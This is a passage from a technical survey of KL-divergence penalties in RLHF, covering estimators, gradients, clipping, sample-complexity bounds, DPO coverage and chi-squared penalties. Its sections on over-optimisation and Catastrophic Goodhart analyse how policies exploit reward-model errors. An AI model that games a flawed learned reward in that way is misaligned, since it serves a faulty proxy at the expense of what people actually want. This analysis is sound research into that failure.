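so training penalises one divergence and rewards the other. For the policy (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the two divergences are 1.48 and 2.66, and the supposed penalty is a bonus of about 1.2. The reason is that k3 is positive whenever π and π_ref disagree about a response. If the policy already produces a response too rarely, subtracting k3 from its reward makes the response rarer still. k1 is negative for such a response, so subtracting it raises the reward and brings the response back.

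Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because the two opposite-KL terms cancel.

### The effect of a token on later tokens

The choice of one token affects which tokens follow and how far their distributions are from the reference. A loss that differentiates each token's KL separately omits this effect, even if the gradient of each term is correct.

In the two-token example, a policy that starts with A and then chooses well gets an average reward of 1.762, while one that starts with B gets 1. But choosing well adds 0.328 to the KL after A and nothing after B. The correct gradient subtracts this KL from the advantage of A, so the trained policy starts with A 60.7% of the time. A token-level loss includes the later reward but not the later KL, so training settles at 68.2%.

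Tang and Munos give a correction that weights each token's gradient by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens:

sum over t of [ sum over s ≥ t of log( π(y_s|x, y_<s)/π_ref(y_s|x, y_<s) ) ] ∇log π(y_t|x, y_<t).

Each token's gradient term leaves out the log-ratios of earlier tokens. A token can't influence what came before it, so their contribution would average to zero and only add noise. In the imitation experiment, gradients for the whole sequence reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss, and the cumulative form was faster than the plain one.

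GRPO's penalty departs further from the intended objective. It compares next-token distributions in the forward direction, but at prefixes from the trained policy. A forward KL between whole responses would use prefixes from the reference. Tang and Munos observe that the result isn't part of the gradient of any standard divergence between responses. The optimum (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) is therefore exact only if each response is a single token.

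### Training runs with k1 and k3

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a competition maths dataset, using samples from the current policy and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
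| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and its stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as the theory predicts. The collapses with k3 in the reward also fit the theory, because that configuration can reward the policy for no longer producing responses that the reference favours.

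Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations on new mathematics problems (MATH500 and MATH²) and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from the MMLU benchmark. Putting k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy throughout. Its average relative gains over k3 in the loss were as follows, with the Qwen figures measured at β = 0.05.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
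| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These comparisons hold β fixed, not the KL. Both configurations did better at smaller β, so whichever restrains the policy less at a given β has an advantage unrelated to bias. Tang and Munos compared methods at equal KL and found little difference, though at a much smaller β.

A further test gives some support to the gradient-based explanation. At β = 0.1, Qwen did better with k3 in both the reward and the loss than with k3 in the loss alone, so the same estimator worked better once its gradient was correct. But a penalty with the correct gradient doesn't always help. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without any penalty did best.

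### Samples from an older policy

Generating responses is slow, so developers often produce a large batch and make several updates with it, or keep generating while training continues. The samples then come from an older policy, π_old. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

The standard correction multiplies each sample by w = π(y)/π_old(y). This weight is very noisy for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, w is about 21,000. Implementations usually correct each token separately, which leaves some bias in the sequence-level gradient. Shah and colleagues note that none of their four configurations is unbiased on old samples.

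DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, multiplies each token's k3 by that token's w and differentiates the product. This corrects for the old samples and also fixes the direction of the KL:

∇(w k3) = w (k3 + 1 − ρ) ∇log π = −w log ρ ∇log π.

The terms in ρ cancel, leaving the gradient of k2 weighted by w. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use the same method with samples from the current policy. In that case w equals 1, but its gradient supplies the part that ordinary differentiation leaves out. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, which is equivalent for samples from the current policy.

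DeepSeek-AI's main reason for the change was stability. Suppose a token is 1,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. Plain k3 multiplies that token's ∇log π by −999, while the corrected version multiplies it by −6.9w. According to DeepSeek-AI, the very large weights made updates noisy and gradually degraded the model's samples. The corrected penalty is still token-level, so it doesn't include a token's effect on later tokens.

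Shah and colleagues also trained on a number puzzle called Countdown, with deliberately outdated samples and a β of 0.005. Runs without a penalty were unstable, but using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised them. The penalty seems to help here mainly by slowing changes to the policy, which keeps old samples relevant, and a biased gradient can do that too.

### Clipping, top-k sums and rounding

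The exponential in k3 can become very large when developers apply k3 to whole responses. A log-ratio of 20 is plausible over hundreds of tokens, and exp(20) is about 485 million. For this reason, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2, which squares the log-ratio instead.

Another remedy is to clip log(π/π_ref) to a range from −τ to τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that this limits the sampling error but changes the objective, and that the change doesn't shrink as the number of samples grows. At the toy optimum, clipping k1 at τ = 0.5 cuts its standard deviation by about half, from 0.77 to 0.39, but also cuts its mean, and so the penalty, by about half, from 0.323 to 0.167. Clipping also caps the total penalty at βτ, however far the policy moves.

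Tang, Chen and He derive a rule for choosing τ. With n prompts, K responses to each and a failure probability δ, developers should clip a fraction

2 [ √( log(4/δ)/(2n) ) + √( log(4/δ)/(2nK) ) ]

of the log-ratios. With four responses per prompt and δ = 0.05, this is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000. The rule minimises an upper bound on the error in evaluating a fixed policy, so it is a sensible starting point for training and no more than that.

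Zhang and Ba reduce the noise without clipping. At each position they compute the KL exactly over the k most likely tokens and use one sampled token to estimate the rest. Modern vocabularies contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, but most of the probability usually falls on a few of them, and k = 32 worked well. The simplest version of this estimator gives the right value but a slightly wrong gradient, which pushes probability from the top k tokens to the others. Zhang and Ba derive a term that corrects this error.

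Their results suggest that an accurate reverse KL isn't always the most useful penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and measured its average accuracy on seven datasets. These runs all used a reference that slowly follows the policy:

| Penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3, one sampled token | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL, correct gradient | 36.4% |
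| Top-k reverse KL, with the extra push kept | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL, correct gradient | 42.3% |

Reducing the noise and correcting the direction helped a little, but penalties that keep the policy's choices more varied, by favouring less likely tokens or using the forward KL, helped more.

Zhang and Ba also disagree with Shah and colleagues about sequence-level penalties. They accept that the sequence-level gradient is the correct one for the stated objective, but argue that token-level penalties work better for long chains of reasoning. As evidence they cite WARP, which has a sequence-level penalty and scored 10.6% on the search tasks, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP is a separate algorithm, so the gap may have other causes. But a sequence-level penalty could plausibly produce such a result, because its gradient weights each token by the sum of all later log-ratios, which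 can be very noisy over thousands of tokens. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in their main experiments.

Rounding causes a different kind of error when the policy and the reference are almost identical, as they are at the start of training. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that subtracting two separately rounded log-probabilities can erase a small difference between them. Computing k3 adds further error because it also subtracts nearly equal numbers. If the log-ratio is 0.0001, k3 is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but rounding a number just below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic can change it by 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is more than k3 itself.

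Amos avoids these errors by subtracting the models' raw scores before normalising them and by using a series expansion for k3 near zero. Amos tests the arithmetic but not its effect on training, and notes that the reward's gradient may outweigh such small errors, but that lower-precision formats make the errors larger.

### Adjusting β and moving the reference

A suitable β depends on the scale of the rewards, which developers may not know in advance. Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during some training runs to reach a chosen KL. After each batch, they computed the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × the limited error. If the KL stays more than 20% above the target, β rises by 2% per batch and doubles in about 35 batches.

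A controller like this uses the penalty to keep the KL near a target, but it works only if the KL estimate is accurate and the penalty's gradient reduces the KL. If clipping halves the measured KL, the policy moves further than intended. With k1 in the loss, raising β doesn't pull the policy back on average, so the controller could keep raising β and add only noise.

Developers can also reset the reference to the current policy after each round of training. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. On the toy problem, three rounds at β = 1, each solved exactly, give (0.006, 0.069, 0.925), the same result as a single round at β = 1/3.

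Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Its parameters are a running average of the policy's:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ.

They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten steps. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.8% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. Because the reference moves, the penalty controls how quickly the policy changes but no longer guarantees that it stays near the original model. If training converges, the policy and the reference coincide and the penalty is zero, however far the policy is from the original model.

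### Current practice and the case for dropping the penalty

Published methods use different estimators. Amos reports that Kimi k1.5 uses k2 and that GRPO, as first described, uses k3. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the corrected k3 and varies the strength of the penalty by domain. DeepSeek-AI found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. Shah and colleagues cite DAPO, an open training system whose developers dropped the penalty to let the model explore further and to avoid keeping a second copy of it in memory.

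Even without a KL penalty, training on a model's own samples tends to keep the model close to where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which they ran with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept much more of their ability on unrelated benchmarks. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only reweight responses the model already produces, while supervised examples can pull it towards any distribution.

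How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification problem, a curve based on the KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. For language models the figure was 71%. In the image problem, supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the base model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distribution that a model learns seems to matter more than the algorithm. The researchers measured KL(π_ref‖π), whereas the RLHF penalty is KL(π‖π_ref).

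Shenfeld and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tends toward the solution nearest the original model. They prove this in a simplified setting, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose y₂ and y₃ in the toy problem are both correct and y₁ is wrong. Exact gradient ascent without a penalty, with a separate adjustable score for each response, reaches 99% accuracy at about (0.010, 0.819, 0.171), where KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.76. The nearest policy with that accuracy is (0.010, 0.594, 0.396), whose KL is 0.64. Further training would eliminate y₃, because y₂, the more common correct answer, always gains faster. Dymetman's three-token model collapsed in a similar way when β was tiny. On-policy training may therefore stay closer to the original model than supervised training does and still lose variety that a penalty would have preserved.

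The link between KL and forgetting is also weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that GRPO caused less forgetting and changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across models, methods and datasets was only 0.52. In its comparison of two kinds of supervised training, a larger KL didn't always come with more forgetting.

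Dropping the penalty can also make training unstable. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters, and Shah and colleagues needed one when training on outdated samples. The favourable results without a penalty come from tasks where a program can check success. With a learned reward model, the scores may be unreliable even if the policy stays closer to the base model than supervised training would keep it.

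## What the KL penalty guarantees when the reward model is wrong

A reward model fitted to a finite number of comparisons always has errors, and the second stage of RLHF optimises the policy against a reward that includes them. For small errors, the resulting loss on the true objective is roughly the variance of the error divided by 2β. In the toy problem at β = 1, overrating y₃ by 0.5 lowers the true objective by 0.030, and halving the error to 0.25 cuts the loss to about a quarter of that, 0.008.

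### The cost of a reward error

Let r be the true reward and r + δ the learned one. Let π* be the tilted policy for r and π̂ the tilted policy for r + δ. (A restricted policy class adds a loss of its own.) The identity for the objective J, with the true reward, gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π*).

Both policies tilt the same reference, so

π̂(y) = π*(y) exp(δ(y)/β) / M,

where M is the average of exp(δ/β) under π*. Taking logarithms and averaging under π̂ gives an exact formula:

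loss = (average of δ under π̂) − β log M.

When δ is small compared with β, the first term is about the mean of δ under π* plus its variance over β. The second is about the same mean plus the variance over 2β. The means cancel and leave

loss ≈ variance of δ under π* / (2β).

Overrating y₃ by 0.5 moves the optimum from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.133, 0.217, 0.649). The variance of the error is 0.062, so the approximation gives a loss of 0.031, close to the exact 0.030. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and causes no loss.

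The approximation can be badly wrong when the error is larger than β. If the reward model overrates y₂ by 1.2, the learned rewards are (0, 2.2, 2), and y₂ ranks above y₃. At β = 1 the loss is 0.176, and the approximation gives 0.149. At β = 0.1 the loss is 0.85, but the approximation gives 0.0005, because π* almost never produces y₂ and the error therefore adds little to the variance. The formula becomes exact if the variance is taken under a policy tilted by r + sδ, for some s between 0 and 1. So if no reward is wrong by more than e, the loss is at most e²/(2β) at any β.

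*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of this kind. It omits the factor of one half, which loosens the bound but doesn't change how fast it shrinks.

### Faster learning rates

With n labels, the mean squared error of a fitted reward typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The loss is proportional to the squared error, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε labels. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, this would take about 1/ε² labels, and cutting the loss tenfold would take a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

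Earlier analyses of the penalised objective, such as one by Xiong and colleagues (2024), obtained the slower rate. As Zhao and colleagues explain, these analyses first bound the loss by the average error under π̂ minus the average error under π*. When y₃ is overrated by 0.5, this difference is 0.060, only twice the true loss. The slower rate comes from the next step, which bounds each average separately by the absolute error under the reference times the largest possible ratio of a policy's probability to the reference's. That ratio is 5 in the toy problem, so the bound grows to 1.0, and halving the error only halves the bound.

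The 2024 analysis reaches the faster rate with two rounds of labelling. Developers first label responses from the reference policy until the fitted reward is accurate to within about β everywhere. They then label responses from the resulting tilted policy and refit the reward. The second round takes on the order of 1/(βε) labels. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known class and that developers can compute tilted policies exactly. With comparisons instead of numerical ratings, the number of labels also grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

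*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) obt4ined the 1/ε rate for a fixed dataset by adding pessimism. This means lowering each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty before tilting the reference policy.

The simplest bound to state comes from Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Suppose there are S prompts with A possible responses each, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Developers observe n noisy rewards for responses that the reference policy produced. Let C be the largest ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With high probability, the pessimistic method has a loss of at most the order of

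- SAC/(βn), if β is above about √(SAC/n);
- √(SAC/n), if β is smaller.

Both statements ignore logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues also prove that, up to these factors, no method can do better in the worst case. We can apply the bound to the toy problem by halving the rewards and β, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. SAC is then 7.9, and 1,000 observations give a bound of about 0.016, ignoring constants.

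A language model has so many possible responses, A, that this version of the bound is useless. Versions for general reward classes replace the number of responses with the complexity of the class, so they are only informative if rewards learned on some responses carry over to others. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that the fast rate also holds for a forward-KL penalty.

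All these fast rates are for reward minus the penalty, and true reward alone behaves differently. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines a separate gap for each quantity. In the toy problem, overrating y₃ by 0.5 raises the average true reward from 1.350 to 1.516, but the objective still falls because the KL rises by 0.196, more than the gain in reward.

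Developers who care only about true reward would have to lower β as they collect data. The tilted policy's average reward can fall short of the maximum by as much as β log(1/π_ref(y)), where y is the best response. Getting within ε of the maximum therefore requires a β of order ε, which turns the sample requirement of 1/(βε) into 1/ε². Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that learning to maximise reward alone takes at least this many samples.

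### Why DPO needs broader coverage

The ratio C in the bound measures coverage, or how well the reference policy's responses represent those of another policy. If rewards span a range R, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) times its smallest value, and Z is at least that smallest value. The tilted policy therefore raises any response's probability by at most a factor of exp(R/β). In the toy problem at β = 1, this limit is 7.4 and the largest actual ratio is 2.6. At β = 0.1, the limit is 485 million.

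Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. Global coverage requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least 1/C, for some constant C. Local coverage limits how much more probable a response can be under a policy than under the reference, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

The counterexample has three responses, of which the reference produces only y₁ and y₂. Suppose DPO learns implicit rewards for these two that are each too low by 0.1, a mean squared error of only 0.01. At β = 1, their combined probability is then exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, instead of 100%. The remaining 9.5% goes to y₃, which the reference never produces, so the KL is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. DPO's loss doesn't reflect this because it contains only log-ratios for responses in the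 dataset.

The KL is infinite only because the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were one in a billion, moving 9.5% of the policy's probability to y₃ would add about 1.7 to the KL, which is substantial but finite.

RLHF measures the KL on the policy's own samples, so the KL would rise if the policy shifted to y₃. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's average learned reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R′. The penalty can't exceed this gain, so the KL is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues then bound the loss by the local coverage constant times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error. Zhao and colleagues (2024) improve the rate under local coverage from 1/ε² to 1/ε.

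The separation also depends on the limit on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail on the same example if the reward model's scores were unlimited. They consider a limit natural for reward models, whose scores developers routinely clip or normalise, but not for DPO's implicit rewards.

Their experiments confirm that DPO controls the KL poorly. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, as their method HyPO does, had the following effect on models that summarise Reddit posts:

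| Model size | Method | KL from reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

### The case for a chi-squared penalty

A policy can have a small KL from the reference and still make some responses far more likely than the reference does. Suppose a policy samples from the reference 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular response that the reference produces once in a billion attempts. Its KL is only 0.15, yet it makes that response ten million times as likely, and the reward model's training data probably contains nothing like it.

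The chi-squared divergence reacts much more strongly. Up to scale and a constant, it is the coverage coefficient

C(π) = average over y drawn from π of π(y)/π_ref(y),

which is 1 for the reference and about 100,000 for the policy just described. The coefficient limits how far reward errors can grow when the policy changes:

average error under π ≤ √C(π) × root-mean-square error under π_ref.

When y₃ is overrated by 0.5, the optimal policy for the learned reward has a coefficient of 2.30. The inequality bounds the average error at 0.339, and the actual average is 0.325.

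*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that KL is too weak to prevent a policy from exploiting reward model errors. It proposes penalising the sum of the KL and χ² divergences instead. The optimal policy then raises no probability by a factor of more than 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, these bounds are 21 and 485 million, ignoring the constant. The paper's algorithm, χPO, is DPO with each log(π/π_ref) replaced by π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), plus clipping.

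They prove a guarantee for true reward alone. With a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy q by at most the order of

V exp(2R) √( C(q) log(|Π|/failure probability) / n ),

where V bounds the differences between implicit rewards and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The class must contain the optimal policy for the combined penalty. Only q needs good coverage, so χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data represent well. The factor exp(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

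An example with four responses illustrates the difference. The reference policy gives a₀ probability one half, a₁ and a₂ 1/(2n) each, and a₃ the rest. The true rewards are 0.5 for a₀, 1 for a₁, and 0 for a₂ and a₃. The reward class contains only one alternative, which swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither a₁ nor a₂ appears in the data, and the fit may then select the wrong reward.

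With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO answers with the worthless a₂ 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02. χPO answers with a₂ only 0.5% of the time and averages 0.497, which is 0.003 less than always answering a₀. Raising β helps DPO, but even at the best β it falls 0.030 short of always answering a₀. Huang and colleagues show that adding a forward-KL term to DPO, as Fisch and colleagues proposed, also fails here.

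Results on pessimism offer an answer to this argument. Ji and colleagues keep the KL penalty but need coverage only of the optimal policy, because they lower uncertain rewards before tilting. Their method would assign a₂ a low reward because it never appears in the data. They cite a result by Wu and colleagues (2025) that a KL penalty without pessimism also achieves the fast rate, but with an extra factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The weakness therefore comes from combining a KL penalty with reward estimates that ignore uncertainty. Developers can correct either one, but estimating the uncertainty of a large reward model is difficult, and χPO doesn't require it.

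Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that penalties with strong enough curvature, including chi-squared, achieve the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. KL doesn't qualify because its curvature shrinks as the ratio π/π_ref grows. This result favours chi-squared, but each rate applies to the objective with its own penalty, so comparing the rates doesn't show which penalty leads to higher true reward. Chi-squared is also noisy to estimate for long responses because it depends on the ratio itself instead of its logarithm.

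### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made over-optimisation a standard concern in RLHF. They trained policies against a learned reward model and evaluated them with a stronger reward model that stood in for human preferences. Beyond some KL divergence, the stronger model's score began to fall while the learned score kept rising.

The toy problem can produce the same curve. With the learned rewards (0, 2.2, 2), which overrate y₂ by 1.2, the exact optima are:

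| β | KL from reference | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.90 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 2.15 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.18 | 1.08 |

At first, lowering β mainly shifts probability from the bad response y₁ to better ones. Once y₁ has almost no probability left, further lowering β shifts probability from y₃ to the overrated y₂. A suitable β keeps the policy near the peak in true reward, but finding that β requires some measure of true reward.

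Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a worse case, in which the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than any exponential distribution would. Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. They prove that if X is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average U and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

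The proof raises the total probability of all responses with U above a threshold t to c/t, keeping their relative odds. These responses score at least t each, so together they add at least about c to the average. The KL is approximately

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

For a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t increases. If P(U > t) = 1/t³ and c = 10, a threshold of t = 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL of 0.15, and a threshold of t = 1,000,000 gives the same gain at a KL of 0.0003. With the light tail P(U > t) = exp(−t), a threshold of t = 1,000 raises the average reward by about 10, but at a KL of 9.9.

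If true value V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference can barely change V's average, so it gains almost no true value. The usual formula for the optimal policy does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed, because Z is infinite at every β and no optimal policy exists. A cap on response length technically rules out heavy tails, but the problem can still arise if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values, and capping the reward prevents it.

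Light-tailed error is safe if it is also independent of true value. The factor exp(U/β) is then the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the optimal policy tilts the distribution of V exactly as it would if the reward model had no errors. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, half of any gain in U is a gain in V, whatever the β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true value grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that V has no upper bound. Their conclusion requires tails light enough to keep Z finite at every β, which rules out a purely exponential tail.

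Independence is a strong assumption, and the table shows what can happen without it. Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can be harmful. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is normal with variance 1, and the reward model makes errors, with variance 4, only when V is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher U then favours responses in this range, where large errors occur, over responses with very high V. V therefore stops growing, though its limit should be 1 rather than the 0 given in the paper. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains Gao and colleagues' results.

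Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average by only 0.02, at a KL of 13.35. These reward models therefore seem safe from the heavy-tail problem, although a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

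### Results for shifting rewards

The objective measured in training uses the learned reward and clipped KL. Tang, Chen and He bound its difference from the true objective by the sum of a sampling error, a clipping error and a reward-shift error. With n prompts, the bound on the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, and more responses per prompt can't make up for too few prompts.

The reward-shift error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by the square root of the coverage coefficient and by a factor that accounts for differences between training and deployment prompts. This bound applies even when the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

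The bound is far too loose for the policies that developers train. It multiplies the reward model's error by the square root of the coverage coefficient, which is always at least exp(KL), since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For HyPO, whose KL is 27.1, the multiplier is therefore at least 750,000. Tang, Chen and He assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the error is below about one in a million. It must allow for the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the responses that the policy favours. If real reward models are useful at such a large KL, it is because they generalise, and the KL alone doesn't ensure that.

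Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that developers know the true rewards on the training prompts. With linear rewards and sufficient coverage of the features, they prove that the loss on new prompts shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Running T steps of gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4) to the bound. The result covers generalisation to new prompts but not errors in the reward model.

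Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses to correct its errors where they matter most, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining can reinforce those errors instead. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update, without accounting for how the policy's responses will change it at the next retraining. The policy can therefore move towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model is then retrained on those responses.

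Their remedy adds a term to the reward that estimates each response's effect on the next reward model. This prevented the collapse in their experiments, including one with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, which neural networks don't guarantee. In their small-scale tests, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true value. Such a model can't be right everywhere, so fitting the newest responses can make it worse on others.
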